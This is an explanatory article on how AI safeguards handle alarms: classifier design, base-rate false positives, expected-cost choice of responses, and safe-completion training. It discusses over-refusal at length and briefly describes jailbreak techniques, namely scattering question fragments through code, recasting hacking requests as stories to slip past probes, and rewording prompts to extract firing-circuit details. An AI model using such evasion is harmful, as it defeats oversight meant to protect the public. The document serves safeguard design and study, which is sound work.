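# What an AI model should do instead of refusing when a safeguard triggers

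## Safeguards, alarms and the responses open to a system

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can produce text on almost any subject, including text that can do harm, such as working instructions for a weapon or a confident false statement about a medicine. Companies that offer AI models to the public therefore use safeguards. A safeguard is any check that can change what happens to a request. Some safeguards are separate programs that inspect the text going in and out, and others are dispositions that the developer trained into the model. An alarm occurs when a safeguard triggers on a request, an answer or an action by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser).

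For years, systems usually responded to an alarm by refusing to give the user any of the content they asked for. Companies now use several other responses as well. The appropriate response depends a good deal on where the alarm arose and what it is about.

A safeguard could easily fire when a user asks which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, describes a case in which 1,000 different users ask this question. A few may mean harm, but most are curious or want to avoid an accident, and the information is easy to find online. Anthropic therefore concludes that the model can probably tell them which products to keep apart and why.

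### The path of one request

Suppose a user types that question into a chatbot. Before the model replies, the text goes through an input check, usually a classifier, which is a model that scores text for a kind of harm and triggers when the score exceeds a set threshold. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company builds one. Anthropic writes down which classes of content are allowed and which are not (recipes for mustard are allowed, but recipes for mustard gas are not), has Claude generate many artificial prompts and answers of each class, and trains the classifier on them.

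A safeguard may check much more than the user's message. On Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026, it checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that users can therefore set off an alarm with words they never typed. Not every alarm reaches the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a slower, more accurate one. Only the second classifier can stop the exchange, so the first can flag traffic often without blocking users.

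Many systems also have a router, a component that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said later that month that the switch is temporary and applies to a single message, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). If the user with the chemicals question had just written about a bereavement, the question might go to a different model from the one that answered the previous message.

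Then the model itself responds. Its answer depends on its training and on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before the conversation. An alarm at this stage is harder to see from outside because no separate program has fired; the model just declines or hedges. With a reasoning model, the alarm sometimes appears in the written reasoning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) prints the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, on a request about igniting pyrotechnic material. The reasoning goes through the weapons policy and concludes that the model must refuse. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude need not act as the last line of defence because there are other safeguards, and this is part of the case for letting the model answer borderline questions generously.

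Most chatbots stream their answers, sending text to the user as the model produces it, and an output check runs during the streaming. In the design of Cunningham and colleagues, the classifier that scored the prompt also scores the answer in small batches. It scores each batch in the context of the whole conversation, because a passage that looks innocent alone can be plainly harmful as a reply to the user's question. An alarm can therefore go off when half the answer is already on the screen. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the stream then ends and the developer's program receives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the program should discard the partial answer unless another model takes over the stream and continues from it.

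Some alarms go off after the user has the full answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains the safeguards for a model with strong hacking abilities, lists offline detection alongside trained refusals and live classifiers. People may also get involved at this stage. In its work against child sexual exploitation, OpenAI has human experts review material only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse. Anthropic has suggested investigating users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. Although a late alarm comes after the answer, the company can still use it to decide what to do about the account or how to train the next classifier.

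An agent goes through these checks many times in one task, and its own actions can raise an alarm even when the user has asked for nothing harmful. For models of Astra's class, OpenAI runs classifiers over the model's reasoning and actions to stop activity that looks unauthorised. If the classifiers pause a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding tool, the user may be asked to review the action before it continues. In the API, which developers use to call the model from their own programs, the task stops.

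### Three kinds of alarm

An alarm for suspected misuse means that the answer might help somebody do harm. Other alarms mean that the model may be about to state something false, or that the conversation is sensitive and the user may be in distress or danger.

Misuse and factual doubt call for different responses because they cause harm in different ways. An answer that could be misused is dangerous because it is correct and usable, so the model can remove the danger by leaving out the usable part. With factual doubt, the danger is that the user will believe a wrong answer. Refusing would prevent that too, but it would also withhold what the model does know and leave an innocent user wondering what they did wrong. OpenAI (2025) draws this distinction in its Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. The remedies for factual errors include expressing uncertainty and giving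 users what they need to decide for themselves. Refusal and safe completion (an answer that stays as helpful as the safety policy allows) apply to certain categories of harmful instruction.

The two alarms also differ in how much a model can safely tell the user about them. A model can safely admit that it does not know what is in a particular drain cleaner, but explaining exactly which words looked suspicious teaches people how to rephrase. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the published instructions for that model, include a rule of this sort for child safety, under which the model should state the principle when it declines and not the cues that led it to decline.

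In a sensitive conversation, the person at risk is the one asking, as when the chemicals question comes from someone who has just described feeling desperate. Under the Fable 5.1 instructions, the model should withhold information they could use for self-harm, much as it would for a suspected poisoner, but stay in the conversation and address the distress. On Claude.ai, Anthropic also runs a classifier for talk of suicide and self-harm. When it fires, a banner offers helplines and a way to chat with a trained professional.

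The topic alone does not show which kind of alarm applies. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people raise violence with ChatGPT because they have read the news, are frightened, are writing fiction, or, occasionally, are planning something. Detecting the topic is therefore not enough to determine the response. More than one alarm can apply at once. For example, a desperate user may be asking about a product whose ingredients the model does not know. In that case, the risk to the user seems the obvious thing to address first.

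### What the model says and what the system does

A model can decline, answer in part, suggest a helpline or admit ignorance, all in its own words, but it cannot do much else. The surrounding software blocks messages, switches to another model, displays banners, pauses agents and writes log entries, and it can do so without the model's involvement.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) distinguishes classifier blocks from refusals by the model, although both reach the developer's program with the same stop reason. If a classifier blocks the request before any output, the program gets an empty answer, usually with a short explanation and a label for the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". The developer decides what to show the user. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked Fable request normally goes to a weaker model, with a notice about the switch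 and a label on the answer. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model.

A classifier runs outside the conversation, so the model receives no record of an alarm unless the system adds a message about it. Without that message, the model can only guess if the user asks on the next turn why the answer broke off. According to the Fable 5.1 instructions, Anthropic may send the model a reminder when a classifier fires, under names such as "cyber_warning" and "ethics_reminder". The same instructions advise caution about tagged text in the user's turn, because users can forge it.

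Training the model to decline gracefully doesn't help users when a classifier cuts them off before the model has written anything. A classifier produces only a score, so it cannot write a careful partial answer.

### The responses, applied to one question

The table defines the main responses and applies each to the question about household chemicals, on the assumption that some safeguard has fired.

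| Response | What happens | With the household-chemicals question |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The response declines the request and gives none of the content the user asked for. | The user reads that the system cannot help with this. |
| Partial answer | The answer gives some of what the user asked for and withholds the rest, whether or not it says so. | The model names products to keep apart and leaves out how much gas they give off. |
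| Safe completion | A model trained for the purpose answers as helpfully as a safety policy allows, without the content that the policy forbids. | The model explains which products react and what to do after an accident, but gives no method for making the gas. |
| Redirection | The response points to another source of help, or another task, in place of the one requested. | The model suggests a poison control centre, or offers to write a guide to storing cleaning products. |
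| Fallback | The system re-runs the flagged request on another, usually less capable, model. | An older model receives the same question and answers it. |
| Escalation | The system puts the case before a person, who may be the user, company staff or an outside authority. | A cleaning firm's assistant holds the reply until the safety officer has read it. |
| Abstention | The model declines to state an answer because it is too unsure of it. | Asked about two particular brands, the model admits that it does not know their ingredients. |
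| Answering and recording | The user gets the answer, and the system keeps a record of the alarm. | The user learns which products to keep apart, and a log entry notes which classifier fired. |

Several of these responses overlap or can be combined. A safe completion that leaves something out is a partial answer, but an answer can also be partial because the stream broke off halfway or because the model trimmed its reply without saying so. Anthropic objects to such silent trimming in its constitution, where it says it wants Claude to make clear where it is not helping and not to pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best. Refusal and redirection often occur together, and a record can accompany any response.

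### Why refusal became the default

Refusal is the simplest response to teach, because each training prompt needs only one of two labels, comply or refuse, and a grader can easily tell whether the model did the right one. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the model was to refuse any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. They regard this as appropriate for early models that could not reason about a policy. Classifiers also favour refusal, because a score above the threshold can stop a message, while somebody has to build any subtler response. On the Claude API, a blocked request still returns a refusal by default, until a developer sets up a fallback.

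When every alarm leads to refusal, every false positive, meaning an alarm on a harmless request, turns a user away. Even a simple question can trigger a false positive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026 led to a downgrade to a weaker model, which is milder than a refusal. The same question later got a normal reply. Anthropic had tuned those safeguards for robustness first, and a stricter threshold generally misses fewer attacks but has lower precision, the share of alarms that come from requests of the kind the safeguard looks for. Anthropic's constitution nonetheless holds that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe choice, because people go without information they need and tasks with a legitimate purpose go undone.

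Better classifiers would not remove this problem entirely. Anthropic has since retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to fire on fewer benign requests, but the new version still fires, by design, on dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. They may be preparing for a national holiday or building explosives. A vaccine researcher can set off the biology classifier when it is working as designed, and under a refuse-on-alarm rule gets the same treatment as a would-be attacker.

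The other drawback is a yes-or-no boundary that depends on wording. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, relays the criticism that refusal training is shallow and brittle because it relies on surface behaviour. Two fireworks prompts from Yuan and colleagues illustrate this. o3 supplied the full specifications of a firing circuit when the prompt was written like an engineering exercise. It refused outright when the prompt requested the same specifications but began with a question about how to light the material at a distance.

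Wording is some evidence of intent, so a system should consider it. Anthropic's constitution recommends more hesitation when a question about chemicals becomes a demand for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home. But phrasing matters too much when a system can only answer in full or refuse. Someone with bad intentions can reword the request until it passes, and an honest user who phrased it badly may never learn that a second try would have worked.

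## Judging how much an alarm says and choosing a response

An alarm is evidence that something is wrong with a request, but often weak evidence. Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier's alarms can be mostly false. How a system should respond depends on how likely the alarm is to be real, and on how bad the consequences of each response would be if the alarm is real and if it is false.

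### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and fires on 0.5% of harmless ones. Of a million requests, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. The classifier fires on 95 of the harmful requests and about 5,000 of the harmless ones, so its precision is 95 out of roughly 5,095, or about 1.9%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models for unethical behaviour, uses the general form of this calculation as one of its scores. Precision is πs / (πs + (1 − π)f), where π is the base rate (the share of requests that are harmful), s is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests on which it fires.

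This calculation is easier with odds. Before the alarm, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 9,999. The classifier fires 190 times as often on harmful requests as on harmless ones (95% against 0.5%), so an alarm multiplies the odds by 190, to about 1 to 53. Halving the false-positive rate would double those odds, while raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would hardly change them.

Computer security faced this problem long before chatbots did. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers had expected. The paper attributes this to the base-rate fallacy, which here means focusing on a low false-positive rate and forgetting how rare real attacks are. It recommends accepting the extra alarms and having analysts sort through them,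 because a stricter detector would miss real attacks. That is reasonable when an alarm only takes some of an analyst's time, but less so when every alarm turns a user away.

Alarms about facts have the same weakness. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models spot false references in academic papers. If 2% of references are false, only 4% of the references that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flags are false.

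The false-positive rate also depends on who is asking. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes, small classifiers applied to the internal activity of the model they guard, for detecting requests for help with hacking. The probe they selected fired on 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts but on 6.7% of harmless prompts about cybersecurity. Harmful requests are presumably also more common among security questions, so an average over all traffic is a poor guide to what an alarm means for a security professional.

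### Adding a second check

Suppose a second check examines every request the first one flagged. It catches 90% of harmful requests and fires on 2% of harmless ones. If the two checks err independently, the second fires on about 86 of the 95 harmful requests and 100 of the 5,000 harmless ones, and precision rises to about 46%. But 14 or 15 of the original 100 harmful requests now get through, up from 5.

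Independence is a strong assumption. The 2% rate is for all harmless requests, and the first check's false alarms are not a random sample of those. They are more likely to be questions about poisons, pathogens or break-ins, which may trigger the second check for the same reasons. If the second check fires on 20% of these false alarms, precision is only about 8%. It could fire on all of them and still have an overall false-positive rate of 2%. Precision would then be about 1.7%, slightly worse than with no second check.

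There is some evidence that language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models and found that they often matched, especially among more accurate models. On one set of questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. These models were not safety classifiers, and the figures for those may differ. Still, a developer should measure the second check's error rate on requests that the first has flagged, rather than multiply the two checks' error rates.

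### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show what a second check can do. In the version that Sharma, Tong and colleagues published in 2025, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output. In automated tests, the system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this rise was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

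The 2026 version has two stages, and only the second can refuse. The first stage is a probe on Claude's internal activity, which adds almost no computation because the model computes that activity anyway. The second stage combines the probe's score with the score from a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the first-stage alarms would have ended in a refusal.

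Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the probe and the separate classifier make the same mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the scores of these two were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks. This result covers only attacks, so it doesn't establish how much their false alarms overlap.

The researchers compared four designs. In the last column, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

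| Design | Compute (2025 design = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025) | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

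The saving in compute is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic cites an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 0.073% for their own implementation of the 2025 design. Against that baseline, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage design without a probe.

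The robustness result is encouraging but rests on few events. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier two-stage design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced between one and two, so the difference could easily be chance. No attacker found a universal jailbreak (one that works across most forbidden questions in a field) against the final system. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the earlier design, with considerable effort and automated tools.

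Most refusals can be mistakes even when a system refuses only 0.05% of requests, which is 500 per million. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, a million requests would include 100 harmful ones. Even if the system refused all 100, the other 400 refusals would be mistakes.

Google DeepMind's design for Gemini uses two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and has a language model judge the rest. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the probe and language model together made slightly fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, though the error bars overlapped, and cost about one-fiftieth as much.

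### Turning a score into a probability

To choose a response, a developer needs to know the probability that an alarm is real, and a classifier's raw score is usually not a reliable estimate of it. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general-purpose language models judge about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled examples, reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing which items they flagged.

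Purpose-built safety classifiers can be overconfident too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that nine of them were overconfident and that their confidence scores were very inaccurate under jailbreak attacks, when reliable scores would be especially useful.

A score calibrated on test data still needs adjusting if that data has a far larger share of harmful items than real traffic. Suppose a score of 95% is correct on a test set that is half harmful. The evidence has then moved the odds of harm from even to 19 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 real requests is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.2%. A developer who reads the original score as a 95% chance of misuse will have the model refuse far too often.

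### Choosing the response with the lowest expected cost

Let p be the probability that a request that triggered the alarm is harmful. For each response, let H be the harm that remains if the request is harmful, and C the loss from giving that response if the request is harmless. The expected loss is p·H + (1 − p)·C, and the system should pick the response that minimizes it.

The following figures are illustrative, and their units are arbitrary because only the ratios between them affect the choice. Refusal allows no harm but causes a harmless user a loss of 10 units. Fallback to a weaker model causes a harmless user a loss of 3 units and allows 20 units of harm, since that model may still help an attacker a little. Answering with a record causes a harmless user no loss but allows 200 units of harm.

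| Response | H | C | Expected cost at p = 1.9% | Expected cost at p = 46% | At p = 1.9%, with harms 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| Fallback | 20 | 3 | 3.3 | 10.8 | 40.9 |
| Answering with a record | 200 | 0 | 3.8 | 92 | 380 |

After only the first check, 1.9% of alarms are real, and fallback has the lowest expected loss. The second check raises that share to 46%, which makes refusal the best response. If the harms are a hundred times larger, refusal is best even at 1.9%, although about 98% of the people refused have done nothing wrong.

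Other researchers use two-option versions of this rule. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) considers an AI agent that can either act on its own judgement or ask a person. It shows that the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs ten times as much as asking, the agent should act only when it is at least 90% sure. The paper also shows that miscalibrated confidence raises the expected cost. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies similar reasoning to content moderation, weighing the cost of an undetected error against that of a human review.

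With more options, the calculation has to include more costs. *RADE* (2026) adds the cost of the first answer, the costs of retries and human reviews weighted by how often they happen, and the cost of each kind of failure weighted by its probability. Some of these costs also vary. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that the threshold for involving a person should depend on how many cases the reviewers have already handled.

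The seriousness of each kind of error should also affect which classifier a developer uses. Hu scores each classifier by adding its false alarms and its misses, weighted by how common harmful content is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, missed 54% of harmful items, yet it had the lowest, and therefore best, score when harmful content was rare, because it raised few false alarms. Other models did better when misses were penalised more heavily.

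Anthropic seems to have reasoned in much this way when it launched Claude Fable 5, though it did not publish a formula. The company says it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at first, including many that were very likely harmless, because misuse could be catastrophic. Blocked requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 5, and a retrained classifier later cut the number sent there by about 85%.

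Fallback can make sense even in such a dangerous field, because H is the harm that remains after the response. In the last column of the table, the harm left by fallback grew a hundredfold along with everything else. If the weaker model could give an attacker almost no useful help, that harm would stay small, and fallback would beat refusal even at high values of p. Developers have to test whether this is true of their particular model.

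### Problems with the rule

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of H, and severity is hard to estimate. Nobody has good data on how often an AI answer leads to a biological attack, or on how much difference the answer makes. Estimates for rare catastrophes could plausibly be wrong by a factor of 100, and the table shows that an error that large can change the response.

Developers can at least state their assumptions. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, because attacks are rare. If 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, those weights would imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is easier to debate than a threshold on a classifier's score.

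A system can also rank alarms by severity without putting a number on the harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds, recording the type of harm and a priority for human review. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. But if only 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct, so the flags are better suited to choosing which conversations to review than to deciding when to refuse.

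Attackers also change their behaviour, which changes p. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite hacking requests as stories. Their selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 9% of the originals. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%, also up from 9%. Choosing the costs more carefully would not help with these missed attacks, because the cost rule applies only after an alarm.

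Treating each request separately creates another difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered fragments of a forbidden question through computer code and had the model reassemble them. Each fragment might look nearly harmless on its own, so it seems better to apply the rule to a conversation, or to an account's behaviour over time, than to one message.

Choosing among three responses requires two thresholds. With the illustrative figures, answering with a record has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 1.6%, fallback has the lowest from there to about 26%, and refusal has the lowest above that. Both thresholds depend on severity. If the harms are a hundred times larger, the thresholds fall to about 0.02% and 0.35%. The original example is close to the lower threshold. If 1 request in 12,000 were harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, answering with a record would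 have a slightly lower expected loss than fallback. When two responses are that close, the choice should not rest on the formula alone.

### Matching responses to alarms

The rule also works for alarms unrelated to misuse, but the quantities change meaning. For factual doubt, p is the chance that the answer is wrong, and C is the loss from withholding a correct one. In a sensitive conversation, p is the chance that the user is in distress or danger. H is then no longer zero for refusal, because turning away someone in danger can leave them worse off. Mentioning a helpline to someone who does not need it has little downside, so a fairly weak alarm can justify it.

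The table lists candidate responses on this basis. "Low" and "high" refer to the probability that the alarm is real, and the boundary between them depends on how much harm a wrong response would do.

| Alarm | Confidence | Severity | Candidate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected misuse, from a cheap first check | Low | Any | A stronger check before the system chooses a response |
| Suspected misuse | Low | Moderate | Safe completion or fallback; answering with a record if the alarm is very weak |
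| Suspected misuse | Low | Catastrophic | Refusal, or fallback if tests show that the weaker model gives little useful help |
| Suspected misuse | High | Moderate or catastrophic | Refusal; escalation to company staff in the gravest cases |
| Factual doubt | Low | Minor | An answer that mentions the uncertainty |
| Factual doubt | High | Minor | A partial answer limited to what the model knows, or abstention |
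| Factual doubt | Low or high | Serious, such as a drug dose | Abstention with redirection to a reliable source, or a check by a qualified person |
| Sensitive conversation | Low | Serious | A normal answer with a brief mention of available help |
| Sensitive conversation | High | Serious | Redirection to human help while the model stays in the conversation |
| Unauthorised action by an agent | Low | Easy to reverse | Letting the action proceed, with a record |
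| Unauthorised action by an agent | Low or high | Hard to reverse | A pause and escalation to the user |

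## Giving the safe part of an answer

A model could give a useful answer to many requests that trigger a misuse alarm by leaving out the dangerous part. Someone who asks how thieves steal cars may be writing a novel or choosing a lock, and a broad account of the common methods would serve either purpose. OpenAI uses safe-completion training to teach its models to answer this way, and introduced it in August 2025 in both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5. Because the model itself learns to leave out the dangerous part, no separate program has to cut the answer off.

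### Judging the answer instead of the request

Safe-completion training teaches a model to consider what its answer would let someone do. With refusal training, o3 answered one of the two fireworks prompts described earlier and refused the other because of the wording. If the safety rule applies to the answer, the prompt's wording should matter much less, since the same details would be equally useful to a bomb-maker however the question was phrased.

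Yuan and colleagues reproduce GPT-5's answer to the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise. The model declines to give component values or the chance of a misfire, and explains that such guidance could enable harm. It directs the user to fire-safety standards, a licensed pyrotechnician and the manufacturer's data sheet. It also offers to draft a list of questions for suppliers, or a circuit template with symbols that the user could replace with the manufacturer's figures.

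This is a much better answer than "I can't help with that", but an honest technician still gets less from GPT-5 than from o3 and has to look up the numbers elsewhere. The example also doesn't show how consistent GPT-5 is, because Yuan and colleagues don't include its answer to the more suspicious wording.

A rule about answers needs a threshold for how much help is too much. OpenAI's new policy on illicit behaviour uses "meaningful facilitation", which means an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The kinds of help it covers are step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosing sensitive data and coming up with ideas. The policy forbids highly actionable or targeted support but allows general information, so the model answers the question about car thieves with an overview.

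An answer's length is a poor guide to whether it crosses this threshold. One sentence explaining why a procedure failed may help an attacker more than a page of background.

The policy still tells the model to refuse politely when a user states a harmful purpose, such as wanting to blow up a building, even if the information requested is general enough to be allowed otherwise. The new approach therefore matters most when the purpose is unclear. An attacker who hides their purpose gets the same general information as everyone else. This is acceptable only if that information is of little use for causing harm, even when the attacker combines several such answers.

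### Teaching the model three ways to respond

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to teach o1 and o3 to reason about its written policies before answering. Each training prompt belongs to a safety category, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy. OpenAI writes a specification of which outputs are safe for each category.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. To make an example, OpenAI adds the relevant specification to a prompt and tells a reasoning model to consult it. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a second model checks each answer against the specification and filters out unsafe ones. OpenAI then trains on the original prompt, without the specification, paired with the reasoning and answer. Since the reasoning discusses the specification, the trained model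 learns to apply it even when it isn't in the prompt.

In deliberative alignment, the added instruction told the model to decide between complying and refusing. In safe-completion training, the model learns to choose among three modes:

- It answers directly when the request is harmless.
- It gives a safe completion, limited to general and non-operational guidance, when the policy restricts the content but does not rule it out entirely.
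- It refuses with redirection when it cannot safely meet any part of the request, and adds a short reason and some constructive alternatives.

In one training example, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The model declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds. This request has no safe part to answer, so the best the model can do is redirect the user.

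The boundary between the last two modes is less clear. GPT-5's reasoning about the fireworks prompt ends with the conclusion that it must refuse politely, but its answer contains enough leads for a professional to make progress. Developers who label training data are likely to disagree over such cases. These disagreements probably do little damage if the reward in the next stage is based on the quality of the answer, not its mode.

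### How the reward ranks possible answers

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers to the training prompts, and reward models give each answer two scores between 0 and 1, based on the prompt and the final answer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The safety score, s, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy and 0 for one that severely or definitely violates it. Minor or borderline violations fall in between. The helpfulness score, h, is high if the answer accomplishes the task the user asked for (direct help) or serves the user's underlying goals and well-being (indirect help), for example by offering relevant alternatives or clearly explaining why the model is declining. The total reward is the product, r = h·s.

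The following scores are illustrative, for three possible answers to a dual-use request.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h·s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with unsafe detail | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Safe completion | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The safe completion scores much higher than both the bare refusal and the unsafe answer, but the refusal scores only slightly higher than the unsafe answer. If a model produced only full answers and bare refusals, the reward would barely favor refusing. The method therefore depends on the model producing some safe completions for the reward to reinforce, which is presumably one reason to start with supervised examples.

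Multiplying the scores also has a weakness, because extra helpfulness can make up for a lower safety score. Suppose a complete answer contains a small violation and scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. Its reward is 0.70. A fully compliant answer that scores 0.65 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety gets only 0.65, so training would favour the answer with the violation.

This problem is limited because h cannot exceed 1, so the reward for an answer can never exceed its safety score. A fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.65 will therefore beat every answer whose safety score is below 0.65. A bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.2 is much easier to beat, because a sufficiently helpful violation could do so with a safety score of just 0.25. Counting indirect help makes the training safer as well as kinder to users, since it raises the reward that a violation has to beat. The problem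 is most serious for requests where the model can offer little safe help, which probably include some very dangerous ones.

This assumes that the safety scores are accurate. Suppose an answer contains a severe violation, which the reward model detects 70% of the time, scoring it 0, and misses 30% of the time, scoring it 1. With a helpfulness of 0.95, the answer gets an average reward of about 0.29, which is less than the safe completion gets but more than the bare refusal gets.

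Squaring the safety score would reduce the incentive for small violations. The complete answer in the earlier example would then get 0.49 and score below the compliant one. A developer could also give no reward below some minimum safety score. Either change would probably make the model more cautious about borderline requests, and a hard minimum would magnify small scoring errors near the cut-off. Yuan and colleagues also mention earlier work that trains models to keep harm below a limit. They do not report experiments comparing the product with any of these alternatives, so it is unclear how much the exact formula matters.

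### How the trained models performed

Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models. The models in the first pair, similar to o4-mini, had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data, but one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. This comparison is closer to what users experience, but it is weaker evidence about the training method because the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

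The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified the intent behind each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, and graded each answer as safe or unsafe. It then graded only the safe answers for helpfulness, from 1 to 4, so the two models' helpfulness averages cover different sets of answers.

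In the matched pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on the other prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones.

That last gain is less dramatic than it sounds, because a bare refusal scores 1 on the grading scale and an answer that only educates the user about safety scores 2. A model could gain a whole point by replacing "I can't help with that" with a paragraph of safety advice. The intent classifier also tended to be conservative, so some prompts it labeled malicious were arguably dual-use, and a partial answer to those may have been more valuable.

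The safe-completion model did worse than the refusal-trained model in one category, giving slightly more unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. This is a plausible drawback of the method, since a model trained to write something useful has more opportunities to reveal too much. Yuan and colleagues believe the additional failures are probably of low severity.

The production models differed more than the matched pair did. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Some of this gap is likely due to other differences between the two production models, especially since the matched pair showed no overall safety gain on malicious prompts.

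Another grader rated how harmful the unsafe answers were without seeing OpenAI's policy. It considered both the severity of the possible harm and its likelihood. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were rated less harmful.

The clearest figures come from biology, where the researchers tested the models on 620 prompts. Most were requests where a fully detailed answer could be dangerous, and some were harmless requests that looked similar. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 3.7% were highly harmful and 11.0% moderately harmful, for a total of 14.7%, compared with 42.7% for o3. In the matched pair, the two models were about equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

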